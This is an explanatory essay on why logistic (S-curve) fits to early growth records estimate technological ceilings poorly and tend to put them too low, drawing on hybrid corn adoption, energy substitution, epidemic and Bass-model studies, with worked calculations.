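# Why fitted logistic curves are unreliable guides to technological ceilings

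## What does a logistic fit claim about a ceiling?

The logistic curve is an S-shaped curve that describes growth towards a limit. It rises slowly at first, then steeply, then ever more slowly as it approaches a level that it does not pass. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst introduced it in 1838 to describe population growth, and the American biologist Raymond Pearl rediscovered it in the 1920s. Economists and engineers later applied it to the spread of new technologies, and some used it to make forecasts. A forecaster who has only the early part of a growth record can fit a logistic curve to it and estimate when growth will start to slow and at what level it will stop. Both estimates have often been badly wrong, even where the curve matched the past almost perfectly. These errors are relevant to current arguments about whether progress in artificial intelligence (AI) is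 close to its limit. They don't show that there is no limit, because growth that passes a forecast ceiling may still have a higher one.

### The equation and its three parameters

Theodore Modis, a physicist and consultant, has fitted logistic curves for decades. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) explains that the rate of logistic growth is proportional both to the growth already accomplished and to the growth that remains. A rumour, one of his examples, spreads faster as more people know it and pass it on, then slows as fewer people are left who haven't heard it.

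With y for the quantity that grows and t for time, the same idea reads

dy/dt = k y (1 − y/L).

The factor y makes growth feed on itself. The factor 1 − y/L slows it down, and Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, call it the damping term. It equals 0.99 when y stands at 1% of L, so at that stage growth is almost purely exponential. It equals 0.5 at half of L and 0.1 at nine tenths. The solution of the equation is the logistic curve:

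y(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0))).

L is the ceiling, in the same units as y. The growth rate k is the proportional rate at which y rises while it is far below L. If k is 0.4 per year, y doubles about every 1.7 years at this stage. The inflection point t0 is the time of fastest growth. The climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/k, or 11 years in this example.

The logistic curve is symmetric about t0, where it equals half of L. This ties the forecast of when growth will slow to the forecast of the ceiling. Someone who uses the curve to argue that growth has just begun to slow is also committed to a ceiling of twice the present level, even if they have no independent reason to believe in it.

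### How a fit proceeds

The best-known early application of the logistic curve to technology is the economist Zvi Griliches's study of hybrid corn, a higher-yielding seed that American farmers adopted from the 1930s. In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) wanted to explain why some states switched much earlier and faster than others, and he used the logistic curve to summarize each state's history in three numbers.

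He first had to choose a measure, and took the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed in each year. That choice was easy, but in other cases the choice of measure largely determines the forecast. Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, fitted Microsoft's revenue both quarter by quarter and as a running total since the company's start. In the quarterly fit, the company lasts and its revenue levels off. In the cumulative fit, the company has a life cycle like a product's, and its quarterly revenue eventually dwindles. Modis calls the two forecasts "dramatically different" and prefers the cumulative one, based on a judgement about what sort of thing Microsoft is.

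Griliches called his choice of curve "somewhat arbitrary". Several S-shaped curves would have worked, and he used the logistic because it was simple to fit and easy to interpret.

The fitting itself is a search. For any trial values of L, k and t0, the analyst subtracts the curve from the observation at each date, squares the difference and adds up the squares:

S(L, k, t0) = Σ [ yᵢ − L / (1 + exp(−k(tᵢ − t0))) ]².

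Software then adjusts the three values until the sum stops falling. Modis recommends dividing each squared difference by the square of that data point's uncertainty, so that reliable observations count for more. He concedes that forecasters can usually only guess at those uncertainties. When he returned to a curve of American AIDS victims after ten years, he found that the statisticians had revised some of his old data by as much as 80%.

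For Iowa, Griliches estimated a ceiling of 100% and a growth rate of 1.02 per year, with the curve passing 10% in late 1935. Those values put the inflection point in late 1937. The fitted curve implies that hybrids covered about 5% of the state's corn acreage in 1935 and 90% in 1940, and the recorded figures are 6% and 90%. For Georgia, he estimated a ceiling of 80% and a growth rate of 0.50 per year, which puts the inflection point more than fourteen years after Iowa's.

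### The straight-line version

Griliches had no software to search over three parameters at once. He used a rearrangement of the logistic equation that many later forecasters also relied on:

log(y / (L − y)) = k(t − t0).

The left side is the logarithm of the growth achieved divided by the growth still to come. Plotted against time, it gives a straight line that is easy to extend, with slope k and a zero crossing at t0. The rearrangement is usually called the Fisher-Pry transform, after *A simple substitution model of technological change* (Fisher and Pry, 1971), which applied it to new products displacing old ones. The Italian physicist Cesare Marchetti also based his energy forecasts on it.

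Because L appears on the left side, nobody can plot a point without first choosing a ceiling. Griliches chose his by trial and error, plotting the data on special graph paper and varying the ceiling until the points fell roughly on a line. He then estimated the slope and position by least squares, leaving out observations below 5% and above 95% of the chosen ceiling. *Logistic Growth Model* (Lipkin and Smith, 2004) teaches students to do much the same, adjusting the assumed ceiling and replotting until the result looks straight enough.

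The calculation below shows how to tell a right ceiling from a wrong one with this method. The values of y come from a logistic curve with L = 100, k = 1 and t0 = 0, and the last three columns give the transform for three assumed ceilings.

| t | y | Assumed L = 90 | Assumed L = 100 | Assumed L = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 1.8 | −3.89 | −4.00 | −4.70 |
| −2 | 11.9 | −1.88 | −2.00 | −2.76 |
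| 0 | 50.0 | 0.22 | 0.00 | −1.10 |
| 2 | 88.1 | 3.83 | 2.00 | −0.24 |

With the correct ceiling, every step is exactly 2. If we assume a ceiling of 90, the line bends upwards and the last step is about 3.6. If we assume 200, it bends downwards and the last step is about 0.9. Most of the bending comes late. Between the first two rows, the steps are 2.01 for a ceiling of 90, 2.00 for the correct ceiling and 1.94 for 200, which are too close to tell apart on a graph of real data.

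The straight line also makes the fit look somewhat better than it is. Griliches reported r², the share of the variation that a fitted line accounts for, at 0.89 or higher in all 31 states he studied, but warned readers to take the figures "with a grain of salt". They measure how closely the transformed points follow a straight line, give less weight to errors in the middle of the curve, and leave out the extreme observations he had discarded.

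### Three things that people call a ceiling

How much of this matters depends on what y measures, because "ceiling" covers quantities of quite different kinds.

If y is the share of people, farms or fields that have adopted something, it cannot exceed 100%. Where adoption is sure to become universal, the forecaster can set L to 100% and has only two parameters left to estimate, as Sandberg and colleagues point out. Often universal adoption is not certain. Griliches's state ceilings ranged from 100% in Iowa and Illinois down to 53% in Louisiana. Griliches (1960), in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, traced the differences to profit, since hybrid seed was unprofitable on much of the land where yields were low and erratic. He added that such a ceiling is "not unique or constant", since better hybrids or a better market for corn would shift it. In 1957 he had put the ceiling at 60%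 for Mississippi and South Carolina, and by 1960 he expected the South to settle at roughly 70 to 80%. The increase may reflect such a shift, but the comparison is loose because the later figure is for a whole region.

The share of a market that one technology holds is also capped at 100%, but it can grow only when a rival's share shrinks. Fisher and Pry assumed that once a new product has taken a few percent of the market from an old one, it will go on to take all of it, which amounts to setting L to 100% in advance. The assumption is reasonable with two competitors but fails with more. Marchetti and Nakicenovic (1979), in *The Dynamics of Energy Systems and the Logistic Substitution Model*, found that an energy source such as coal or oil usually stops gaining share before it has the whole market, because a newer source arrives and pushes it into decline. The peak then depends on a competitor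 that may not exist yet when the forecaster draws the curve. Market share also doesn't measure volume, and a product can lose share for decades while its makers sell more of it every year. Peterka (1977), in *Macrodynamics of Technological Change*, stresses that the Fisher-Pry model describes a product's fraction of the market and not its total production, which responds to many outside influences and behaves much less regularly.

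Measures of a technology's performance, such as the number of transistors on a chip, the speed of an aircraft or the length of task that an AI system can complete, have no built-in maximum like 100%. Physics presumably sets some limit, but it may lie a little above the present level or many orders of magnitude above it, and the units of measurement don't indicate which. The forecaster has to estimate the ceiling, L, from the data or choose it on other grounds. Modis did the latter in 2012 when he drew an S-curve through the number of transistors in Intel's microprocessors. He constrained the curve to reach its ceiling by the late 2020s, a date he considered conservative but did not derive from the data. This is a legitimate approach, and engineering knowledge may well be a better guide than a fit, but the ceiling in such a graph is an assumption and deserves to be scrutinized as one.

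Evidence about one of these ceilings does not carry over easily to another. Most of the best-known successes of logistic fitting concern adoption or market share, where the forecaster knew the highest possible value of L before starting. Claims that a technology is about to stop improving, however, are about performance.

### Fitting the past and forecasting the future

The method caught on because the curve has only three parameters, each with a plain meaning, and there is usually a believable mechanism behind it. For hybrid corn, Griliches observed that the supply of seed could grow exponentially, but the total amount of corn planted limited the market for it and so damped its growth. Modis trusts a fit only when something can multiply and has a limited niche to fill, and many products seem to meet both conditions.

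Logistic curves fit many past technological substitutions well. Peterka reproduces Fisher and Pry's list of 17 substitutions, including oxygen furnaces replacing open-hearth steelmaking (10.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of the market) and synthetic rubber replacing natural rubber (58 years). When time is rescaled, nearly all of them fall on one line, and the main outliers come from the wartime push for synthetic rubber. Marchetti and Nakicenovic analysed about 300 examples from the energy industry and reported consistently good fits. They considered this "a very sound basis" for prediction, though they added warnings and described their work as centred on the past.

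Trouble starts when a logistic curve is used to forecast from a partial record instead of describing a complete one. When Griliches fitted the curve for Iowa, farmers there had long since switched to hybrid seed almost completely, so the data already showed the ceiling and the curve described the path to it. He regarded his curves as "a summary device", a little more sophisticated than an average and to be treated in the same spirit. A forecaster with half a record needs the curve to estimate a ceiling that the data don't yet show. Sandberg and colleagues call fitting a full record backcasting, and they argue that it doesn't justify the same confidence in a forecast, because the forecaster is missing all of the future data, which are not a random sample of the whole.

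A logistic fit uses the same equation and returns the same three parameters whether L is a level that growth has already reached or one that nobody has seen. Fisher and Pry's list mixes the two cases. Alongside completed histories, it includes the replacement of metal by plastic in cars, with a halfway date of 1981, ten years after their article appeared.

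## Why do early data say so little about the ceiling?

The early part of a logistic record looks almost exactly like an exponential curve, which has no ceiling. Any information about the ceiling, L, must come from how far growth has already fallen short of exponential. Far below the ceiling, this shortfall is usually smaller than the measurement errors.

### The exponential inside the logistic

Suppose that growth had never slowed. It would have followed a pure exponential, which we can call x:

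x(t) = A exp(kt), where A = L exp(−k t0).

A is the starting level, the value of x at time zero. Substituting x into the logistic equation gives

y = x / (1 + x/L).

While x is tiny compared with L, the denominator is almost exactly 1, so y is almost exactly x. L then has almost no effect on the curve, which depends on A and k. The proportional shortfall, (x − y)/x, is exactly y/L. A quantity at 1% of its ceiling is therefore 1% below the exponential it first followed, and a quantity at 10% is 10% below.

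The table compares two curves that have the same starting level and growth rate but ceilings of 100 and 1,000.

| Doublings of x | x | y if L = 100 | y if L = 1,000 | Second curve higher by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.9% |
| 3.3 | 10 | 9.09 | 9.90 | 8.9% |
| 5.6 | 50 | 33.3 | 47.6 | 43% |
| 6.6 | 100 | 50.0 | 90.9 | 82% |

Each curve reaches its inflection point when x equals L, so raising the ceiling tenfold delays that point by ln(10)/k, or about 3.3 doubling times. If the quantity doubles every year, growth on the second curve starts to slow more than three years later than on the first and levels off ten times as high. Yet the two curves stay within 9% of each other until x reaches 10.

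Even that comparison makes the forecaster's task look easier than it is, because it holds k fixed. In practice nobody knows k in advance, and the fitting software adjusts it along with L. If we lower the growth rate of the second curve by about 3%, it stays within roughly 1% of the first from x = 1 to x = 10, even though its ceiling is 1,000 rather than 100. The curves are easier to tell apart with data up to x = 50, when the first has reached a third of its ceiling. Even the best adjustment of k and A then leaves errors of about 7%.

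### Three perfect observations would be enough

With no measurement error at all, the problem would vanish. Turning the equation for y upside down gives

1/y = 1/x + 1/L.

The first term shrinks by a constant factor in each time step and the second never changes, so three exact, equally spaced observations are enough to separate them and find L.

For example, a curve with a ceiling of 100 gives readings of 2.439, 4.762 and 9.091 when x is 2.5, 5 and 10, one doubling time apart. Solving for the ceiling L from these readings returns 100. If the middle reading is 1% too low, the same calculation returns about 916, and if it is 1% too high, about 56. The true inflection point lies 3.3 doubling times after the last reading, but the estimate is 7.0 with the low reading and 2.3 with the high one. If the middle reading is 2% too low, no positive value of L fits, because the three points then rise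 faster than an exponential.

In model fitting, a parameter is called structurally identifiable if perfect data would determine it, and practically identifiable if the available data can. *Think before you fit* (2025), a review for biologists, draws this distinction and warns that weakly identifiable parameters can undermine predictions beyond the data used for the fit. The ceiling of a logistic curve is structurally identifiable. *Structural and Practical Identifiability of Phenomenological Growth Models for Epidemic Forecasting* (2025) shows that this is also true of a more flexible version of the curve, where perfect counts of new cases would determine the final size of an epidemic. But early in the record, the ceiling is usually not practically identifiable.

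### How L and t0 trade off

Fisher information measures how much a set of observations reveals about a parameter. Roughly, it describes how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value. Sharp, Browning and colleagues (2022) explain in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* that its inverse sets a lower limit on the variance of any unbiased estimate (the Cramér-Rao bound), and that information from independent observations is additive.

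With A and k held fixed, the derivative of y with respect to the ceiling L is (y/L)². An observation whose error has standard deviation σ therefore contributes (y/L)⁴/σ² to the information about L. Because of the fourth power, early observations are nearly worthless for estimating the ceiling. If the errors are the same size throughout, one observation at half the ceiling carries as much information about L as 625 observations at a tenth of it. If the errors grow in proportion to y, as they may when people measure in percentages, the number falls from 625 to 25.

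These figures still assume that the forecaster knows A and k. With several unknown parameters, Fisher information is a matrix that describes how the fit responds to changes in combinations of parameters. *Geometric analysis enables biological insight from complex non-identifiable models using simple surrogates* (Browning and Simpson, 2022) interprets each eigenvalue of this matrix as the curvature of the fit in one direction. An eigenvalue close to zero means the parameters can change a lot in that direction with hardly any effect on the fit. If an eigenvalue is exactly zero, the data leave at least one parameter completely undetermined.

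Early data on a logistic curve determine A = L exp(−k t0) fairly well, but not the ceiling L and the inflection time t0 separately. For a given growth rate k, any pair of L and t0 that gives the same A produces nearly the same early curve. Doubling the ceiling therefore barely changes the early curve if the inflection point also moves later by one doubling time. With k = 1 and A = 1, a ceiling of 1 goes with an inflection point at time 0, a ceiling of 10 with one at 2.3, and a ceiling of 100 with one at 4.6.

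Sandberg and colleagues mapped the average squared error of a fit for many combinations of L and t0 as they added data over time from a slightly noisy S-curve. At first, a vast range of combinations fitted about equally well. With more data, the range narrowed to a long trench of low error, and a single lowest point stood out only once enough of the curve had appeared. Fitting software that stops in the trench still reports one ceiling and one date. Small errors in the data largely determine which point it reports, and the printed curve doesn't show that a very different pair of numbers would have fitted almost as well.

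The ceiling can't be lower than the level growth has already reached, but early data may set no upper limit on it. Browning and Simpson show this with simulated measurements of a tumour spheroid, a small ball of cancer cells grown in a laboratory. Using 22 evenly spaced observations from the first five days, they could establish only that the final radius would exceed those already observed. They call a parameter that the data limit on only one side "one-sided identifiable".

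### Which part of the record informs which parameter

Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate. In *Inference-based assessment of parameter identifiability in nonlinear biological models* (2018), which Sandberg and colleagues cite, Daly, Gavaghan and colleagues tracked how sensitive an S-shaped growth model was to its parameters over time. Early on, the model responded strongly to changes in the growth rate, k, and hardly at all to changes in the ceiling, L. After the inflection point this reversed, and new data helped to determine L but no longer k. A long early record can therefore yield a very precise growth rate, which is easily mistaken for evidence that the whole fit is precise.

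Sharp and colleagues found a similar pattern in simulated data on a regrowing coral reef. They took their parameters from a real reef, where coral cover was approaching a ceiling of about 80% of the area, and generated 30 observations per test, divided equally among two or three dates. Simulated cover was about 10% of the ceiling on the early date, about 82% on the middle date and more than 99% on the late date. They then estimated the growth rate and the ceiling, treating the starting level and the size of the errors as known.

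With early and middle observations only, the 95% confidence region for the growth rate and the ceiling was "extremely wide", and the best estimate was relatively poor, even though the observations reached 82% of the ceiling. The early group fixes the growth rate only roughly, so a slower curve with a higher ceiling can pass close to both groups. The region did have an upper end, so the ceiling was still technically identifiable. When Sharp and colleagues instead treated the ceiling as known and estimated the growth rate and the starting level, early and middle data did better than the same number of observations spread over all three dates. Middle and late data could not determine those two parameters.

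In *Parameter uncertainty in dynamical models*, Karami, Smirnova and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on epidemic curves. They simulated an outbreak with a final size of 20,000 cases, fitted a generalized logistic curve to progressively longer stretches of it, and repeated each test 500 times. They measured uncertainty as the ratio of the confidence interval's upper end to its lower end. Of the three parameters they estimated, the final size was the least certain, and data from before the peak in new cases (the inflection point of the cumulative curve) did little to constrain it. With the noisier kinds of data, the uncertainty could even grow as the epidemic began to slow. It dropped sharply once the data included observations from after the peak.

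### Two small tests with a known answer

After seeing someone extrapolate a logistic curve from its left tail alone, the mathematician John D. Cook tested whether he could recover a known ceiling from such data. In *Trying to fit a logistic curve*, Cook (2025) generated data from a curve with L = 1, k = 1 and t0 = 0, where L is the ceiling. He drew 16 random times between −5 and −2, computed y at each and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. He planned to repeat this 1,000 times and report the range of fitted ceilings.

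The software failed to converge, meaning it kept adjusting the parameters without settling on a best set. It failed again when Cook extended the data to the inflection point at time 0. With data up to time 2, when the curve is at 88% of its ceiling, the fits converged and gave ceilings between 0.83 and 1.70. With data up to time 3, when the curve is at 95%, the estimated ceilings ranged from 0.90 to 1.18.

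The first of these tests is harsh. Between times −5 and −2, the average height of the true curve is about 0.04, so the typical error was larger than the quantity being measured. Cook doesn't report how many of the fits failed, and a different program or better starting values might have produced an answer where his did not. But an answer from such data would have been of little use, and Cook remarks that numerical trouble of this kind often means someone is trying to solve the wrong problem. The later results are more informative because the software fitted those data without trouble. A forecaster who had watched growth reach 88% of its ceiling, and who knew that the curve was logistic, could still have overestimated the ceiling by 70%.

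Sandberg and colleagues ran a similar test, using the same true curve as Cook, with a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of possible values for each parameter, called a prior, and reweights them according to the data. They took five observations at times −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1, again with errors of 0.05. By the last observation, the true curve had reached 27% of its ceiling. The prior treated all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely. Over 500 repetitions, the estimates of L averaged 0.88, with a standard deviation of 0.14. When they gave the method the correct growth rate, the average rose to 1.04, with a standard deviation of 0.19.

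The average error from five poor observations at the bottom of the curve was only 12%, or 4% with k known, in large part because of the prior. The prior ranged from 0 to 2, which is centred on the true ceiling of 1, so a forecaster who ignored the data would have estimated L at exactly 1. Adding the five observations without knowing k moved the average estimate away from the truth. The prior also ruled out every ceiling above 2, and higher ceilings are the ones that early data cannot exclude. If it had ranged from 0 to 20, the average estimates would probably have been well above 1.

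The modest standard deviations don't prove that the method is precise either. If the data contained no information, the method would return the same estimate every time and the standard deviation would be zero. Sandberg and colleagues caution that the uncertainty in a single trial is far larger than it appears from these averages. They use the test to argue that knowing the growth rate improves the estimate of the ceiling, and knowing it does bring the average closer to 1. But if the reported standard deviations describe the spread between trials, as they appear to, the typical error in any one trial was about 0.18 without the growth rate and 0.19 with it. That makes the benefit in this test doubtful for a forecaster, who gets only one trial.

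### What better measurement can cure

When errors are independent, measuring more often improves the estimate of the ceiling, but slowly. Cook found that extra points narrowed the range of fitted ceilings when the software converged, but did not affect whether it converged. A commenter on his post tried 10,000 observations from the left tail, using a Bayesian method with loose priors. The fit determined the growth rate to within about 10%, but the ceiling and the inflection point remained poorly determined.

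Suppose that errors have a standard deviation of 5% of the ceiling, as in both tests, and that the forecaster knows A and k exactly. The formula for Fisher information then shows that estimating L with a standard deviation of 10% takes four observations at half the ceiling, but 2,500 at a tenth of it. Measuring more precisely helps more than measuring more often, since cutting the errors to a tenth of their size would reduce the 2,500 observations to 25. Such precision may be feasible in a laboratory, but it rarely is for the records that technology forecasters use, which often consist of one figure a year compiled by someone else. Forecasters also have to estimate A and k.

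It is also generous to assume that measurement errors are independent. An instrument that reads high today will probably read high tomorrow, and a statistical agency that undercounts something one year tends to undercount it the next. In *Optimal experimental design for parameter estimation in the presence of observation noise*, Qi and Baker (2025) studied how such correlation affects a logistic fit by searching for the best times to take between three and ten measurements of a population that grows from 9% of its ceiling until it levels off. With independent errors, the best schedule had two groups of measurements during the climb and a third near the end, when the population had reached its ceiling. With strongly correlated errors, the best schedule spread most of the measurements across the first half and usually kept a single one for the end. Two measurements taken close together then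 share much of the same error, so the second adds little information. By the same reasoning, a forecaster who replaces annual figures with weekly ones may have fifty times as many points but hardly any more information.

Correlated errors can also make an estimate of the ceiling look more precise than it is. When Qi and Baker generated data with correlated errors and analysed them as if the errors were independent, the confidence interval for the ceiling came out too narrow and the one for the growth rate too wide. Most routine fits also assume independence, but Qi and Baker's data covered the whole curve, so their result does not show how large the effect would be for an early record.

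Even perfect early measurements would help only if growth really is logistic. The logistic equation ties the first slight slowing, a shortfall of y/L in the proportional growth rate, to the level at which growth stops. If growth instead slows later or more abruptly, early data may contain no trace of the slowing.

A different kind of information would help more. *Think before you fit* recommends measuring different quantities, refining the model and adding prior knowledge. For example, a forecaster in the mid-1930s would have learned little about the eventual ceiling for hybrid corn from weekly counts of the acreage already planted with it. A survey of how much land had yields high enough to make the seed profitable would have been far more useful.

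## How much of the curve must be seen, and which way do the estimates err?

Forecasters who have only the growth record must judge whether it covers enough of the curve to estimate the ceiling. A well-known rule of thumb is that half is enough. Thresholds in other studies range from a third of the ceiling to nearly all of it, and most report that estimates made too early tend to put the ceiling too low.

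### The half-curve rule

The rule comes from a simulation by Alain Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*. They generated artificial records from known logistic curves, added random errors and fitted a logistic curve to each record. They ran about 35,000 fits, varying the size of the errors and the part of the curve the data covered, and tabulated the uncertainty in L, k and t0 at different confidence levels. A forecaster can look up the likely error in these tables before fitting a curve.

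In their summary, Debecker and Modis state that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling's uncertainty will be less than 20% at 90% confidence. Modis's 1992 book *Prediction*, excerpted in *S-curves (Theodore Modis)* (2021), gives the same odds, "nine times out of ten". When Modis restated the rule in 2007, he cited the same study but put the confidence level at 95%, which would cut the share of forecasts that miss by more than 20% from one in ten to one in twenty. The 90% figure is safer to use because it appears in the study's own summary.

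The rule applies to records that resemble the simulated ones. Every simulated record followed a logistic curve, so the 20% does not account for growth that slows in some other way. The simulated errors were random deviations, apparently independent of one another, but errors in real records are often related.

The rule of thumb also leaves out the number of observations, which matters a great deal. Suppose the errors are independent, each is 10% of the value measured, and the forecaster has to estimate all three parameters. A Fisher information calculation then indicates that about 95 observations, spread evenly in time between 1% and 50% of the ceiling, are needed to estimate L to within 20% at 90% confidence. With 20 such observations, the uncertainty is more than 40%. The calculation is only approximate for short records, but it suggests that the rule is too optimistic for a technology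 with one figure a year.

### Knowing that half the curve has passed

A more basic difficulty is that nobody can tell whether a record covers half of the curve without knowing the ceiling. In his 2007 version, Modis refers to data covering about half of the *fitted* curve. A forecaster can check that condition, but only by trusting the estimated ceiling, whose accuracy is in question.

Suppose that growth has reached 10% of its true ceiling and that a fit wrongly places the inflection point at the present. The fitted ceiling is then twice the current level, or 20% of the true one. The data cover half of the fitted curve, so under the rule the error should be less than 20%, but the true ceiling is five times the fitted one.

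Sandberg and colleagues produced this kind of error in a simulated contagion. They refitted an S-curve as cases accumulated, and each fit placed the inflection point close to the date of the forecast until the real one arrived. Anyone publishing these forecasts as they came out would have repeatedly announced that growth was about to slow before eventually being right. At each date, the fitted curve would also have seemed about half complete.

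Constance Crozier illustrated the same problem in April 2020 with a short animation, *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, which redraws the forecast of an S-curve as new data points arrive. The forecasts shift a great deal, although the underlying curve never changes. *Why is forecasting s-curves hard?* (2020), a blog post written in response, concludes that a forecast is of little use without an estimate of its uncertainty. A wide uncertainty band around each of Crozier's forecasts would have shown viewers that they should not take the early ones literally.

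Real data from the same spring behaved similarly. *Asymptotic estimates of SARS-CoV-2 infection counts and their sensitivity to stochastic perturbation* describes logistic fits to French case counts from 4 to 20 March 2020. The researchers removed days from the start of the record and, separately, from the end. Removing the most recent days changed the fits more. The forecast therefore depended heavily on the newest figures, and a large error in the last one could change the whole forecast.

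### Other thresholds

Tatrai and Varallyay, who fitted logistic curves to COVID-19 case counts, put the threshold at one third of the ceiling, lower than Debecker and Modis did. A study of a Zika epidemic found that estimates of its final size did not settle until just after the turning point. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that forecasts tend to be poor unless the data span the inflection point. In drug studies, where the S-curve relates a drug's effect to its dose or concentration, researchers have found that the data need to reach about 95% of the maximum effect. Technology forecasters have to wait for data that close to the ceiling, which pharmacologists can often get by testing a higher dose.

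These thresholds differ partly because they refer to different properties of the estimates. Estimates can be unbiased but too scattered to use, and they can stabilize before they are accurate enough for a particular decision. The required fraction of the curve also depends on the size and type of the errors, so no single threshold works for every record.

*A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford doctoral thesis (Wagenvoort, 2026), contains the largest recent set of tests. Wagenvoort simulated 10,000 records for each of many cut-off points along a logistic curve, each with 50 annual observations and a growth rate of 0.3 per year. Wagenvoort then fitted the records in two ways, using the straight-line version of the curve and applying ordinary least squares to the curve itself. The simulated errors were constant in size on the straight-line scale, which suits the first method but not the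 second.

When the data stopped at 5% of the ceiling, the results were as follows.

| | Straight-line fit | Direct least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Median estimate of the ceiling | 0.4 L | 0.7 L |
| Range of the middle half of estimates | 0.2 L to 0.55 L | 0.2 L to 20 L |

In this test, the bias persisted until the data reached 30 to 40% of the ceiling. In a variant that added new observations without dropping old ones, the bias appeared only in records that stopped below 25%. With errors proportional to the level of growth, it lasted only until 10 to 15%, and it nearly vanished when Wagenvoort made those errors smaller. Even at 40%, only the typical estimate is about right, so a forecaster with a single record may still not be close.

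All of these thresholds depend on a ceiling or an inflection point that is still unknown. A forecaster can get around this by knowing the ceiling independently, as with adoption that is sure to become universal, or by waiting until yearly growth has clearly peaked and declined. Even a clear decline may be temporary, though, if a recession or a shortage caused it. Refitting the curve as new data arrive also helps. If the estimated ceiling is still rising each year, the record is too short, whatever fraction of the fitted curve it appears to cover.

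### The low-ceiling bias

Modis himself acknowledged in 2007 that all fitting programs produce logistic fits that are "generally biased toward a low ceiling", and that the fitted curve flattens as early and as low as the procedure's constraints allow. Uncertain data make the bias worse because they leave the program more room to adjust the parameters.

To compensate, he fits the curve several times with different weights on the data points and keeps the fit with the highest ceiling, which is usually one that weights recent data heavily. He adds that the forecaster must do this "within reason" and use judgement.

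The correction moves the estimate in the right direction, but the procedure doesn't determine how far. The highest of ten estimates tends to exceed the highest of three, so the answer depends on how many weightings the forecaster tries. The look-up tables also no longer give the error, because Debecker and Modis calculated them for ordinary fits, not for the highest of several. Even with the correction, Modis's forecast for American Nobel laureates was 18% too low ten years later.

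How low the early estimates fall varies considerably. In the simulated contagion they were near twice the current level, because the fits kept placing the inflection point near the present. One likely reason is that a logistic curve is almost straight around its inflection point, so if random errors make the latest stretch of a record look roughly straight, the best fit puts the inflection point there. Early estimates tend to be near twice the current level, but not always. Wagenvoort's median straight-line estimate at 5% of the ceiling was eight times the current level, and it put the inflection point seven years ahead when it was actually ten years ahead.

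### Why the errors are lopsided

Part of the bias probably arises because forecasters don't publish fits that fail to give a finite ceiling. This is an inference rather than a result from the studies above. Early in a record, errors can hide the true slowdown. Errors that bend the record downwards produce a low, finite ceiling, while errors that bend it upwards produce an infinite one or stop the software from converging. The forecaster discards such a fit, or decides that it is too early for a forecast and publishes nothing. Published forecasts therefore come disproportionately from records that happened to bend downwards.

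In the example of three readings from a curve with a ceiling of 100, suppose the first and last readings are exact and the middle one is equally likely to be off by −2%, −1%, 0, 1% or 2%. These errors give, in order, no finite ceiling, 916, 100, 56 and 40. If we keep all five results and rank the first as the highest, the median is 100, the true ceiling. If we drop the fit with no ceiling, the median falls to 78. If we also reject 916 as absurd, it falls to 56. These two exclusions would each seem sensible to someone looking at a single graph, but together they nearly halve the median.

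Discarded fits can't explain all of the bias. Wagenvoort let the software search for ceilings up to 100 times the true one, and the median estimate was still too low. The trade-off between L and t0 also contributes, because it lets a very low ceiling match the early data.

### The same bias in product adoption

Marketing researchers met this problem in the Bass model, which forecasts how many people will eventually buy a new product. The model has a market size m, which is the ceiling, and two coefficients. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers people who buy independently of others, and the coefficient of imitation, q, covers people influenced by earlier buyers. With N for the number of buyers so far,

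dN/dt = (p + q N/m)(m − N).

If p is zero, this becomes the logistic equation with L = m and k = q.

Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, began by observing that published estimates of market size were often close to the number of people who had already bought the product when the data ended. That would be a remarkable coincidence if the estimates were sound, because researchers had stopped collecting data at many different points in the products' histories.

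Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997) refitted the Bass model to twelve innovations as later observations came in. On average, when the observed number of buyers rose by 10%, the estimated market size, which is the model's ceiling, rose by about 5%, the coefficient of imitation fell by about 10% and the coefficient of innovation rose by about 15%. If the ceiling kept rising with the number of buyers at this rate, a doubling of buyers would raise the estimated ceiling by roughly 40%.

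Such a drift could reflect a real rise in the ceiling, since the population may have grown or falling prices may have brought in new customers. Van den Bulte and Lilien therefore ran simulations in which the Bass model was exactly right and its parameters never changed. The estimates still drifted by about the same amounts. In conditions typical of marketing data, the model could underestimate the market size by 20% and overestimate the coefficient of imitation by 30%. The bias was larger when the data contained more error or ended further below the ceiling, and smaller when there were more observations.

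They attribute the bias to data that contain too little information for the number of parameters. When they tried more flexible versions of the model on six innovations to make it more realistic, the estimates drifted more. The extra parameters gave the software more ways to match the same limited data.

The bias of 20% is much smaller than Wagenvoort's at 5% of the ceiling, where the median estimate was 30 to 60% too low. The two sets of simulations differ in their models, errors and stages of growth, so forecasters can't use either figure as a standard correction for other records.

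### When estimates run high

Although the typical estimate is too low, a particular one can be far too high. In Wagenvoort's tests, a quarter of the direct least-squares estimates were at least 20 times the true value when the data reached 5% of the ceiling, so the average estimate was much too high even though the median was too low. John D. Cook's small test, with data up to 88% of the ceiling, also produced estimates both above and below the true value.

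Estimates can also be too high because growth isn't logistic. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The impact of heterogeneity and ill-conditioning on diffusion model parameter estimates*, examined simulated data and twelve real adoption records. They found that early Bass estimates could be too low or too high, drifting up or down as data accumulated, depending on whether the adoption data were skewed further to the left or to the right than the model predicts.

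Assuming the wrong curve shape can produce a large error in the forecast ceiling, even with perfect measurements. The logistic damping term 1 − y/L can be generalized to 1 − (y/L)^β, where β controls how soon growth starts to slow (β = 1 gives the logistic curve). Suppose that a forecaster at 10% of the ceiling measures the proportional growth rate and its rate of decline without error, and assumes logistic growth. If β is actually 2, the slowdown comes later than the logistic curve implies, and the forecast is about five times the true ceiling. If β is 2/3, the slowdown comes earlier, and the forecast is about 35% too low.

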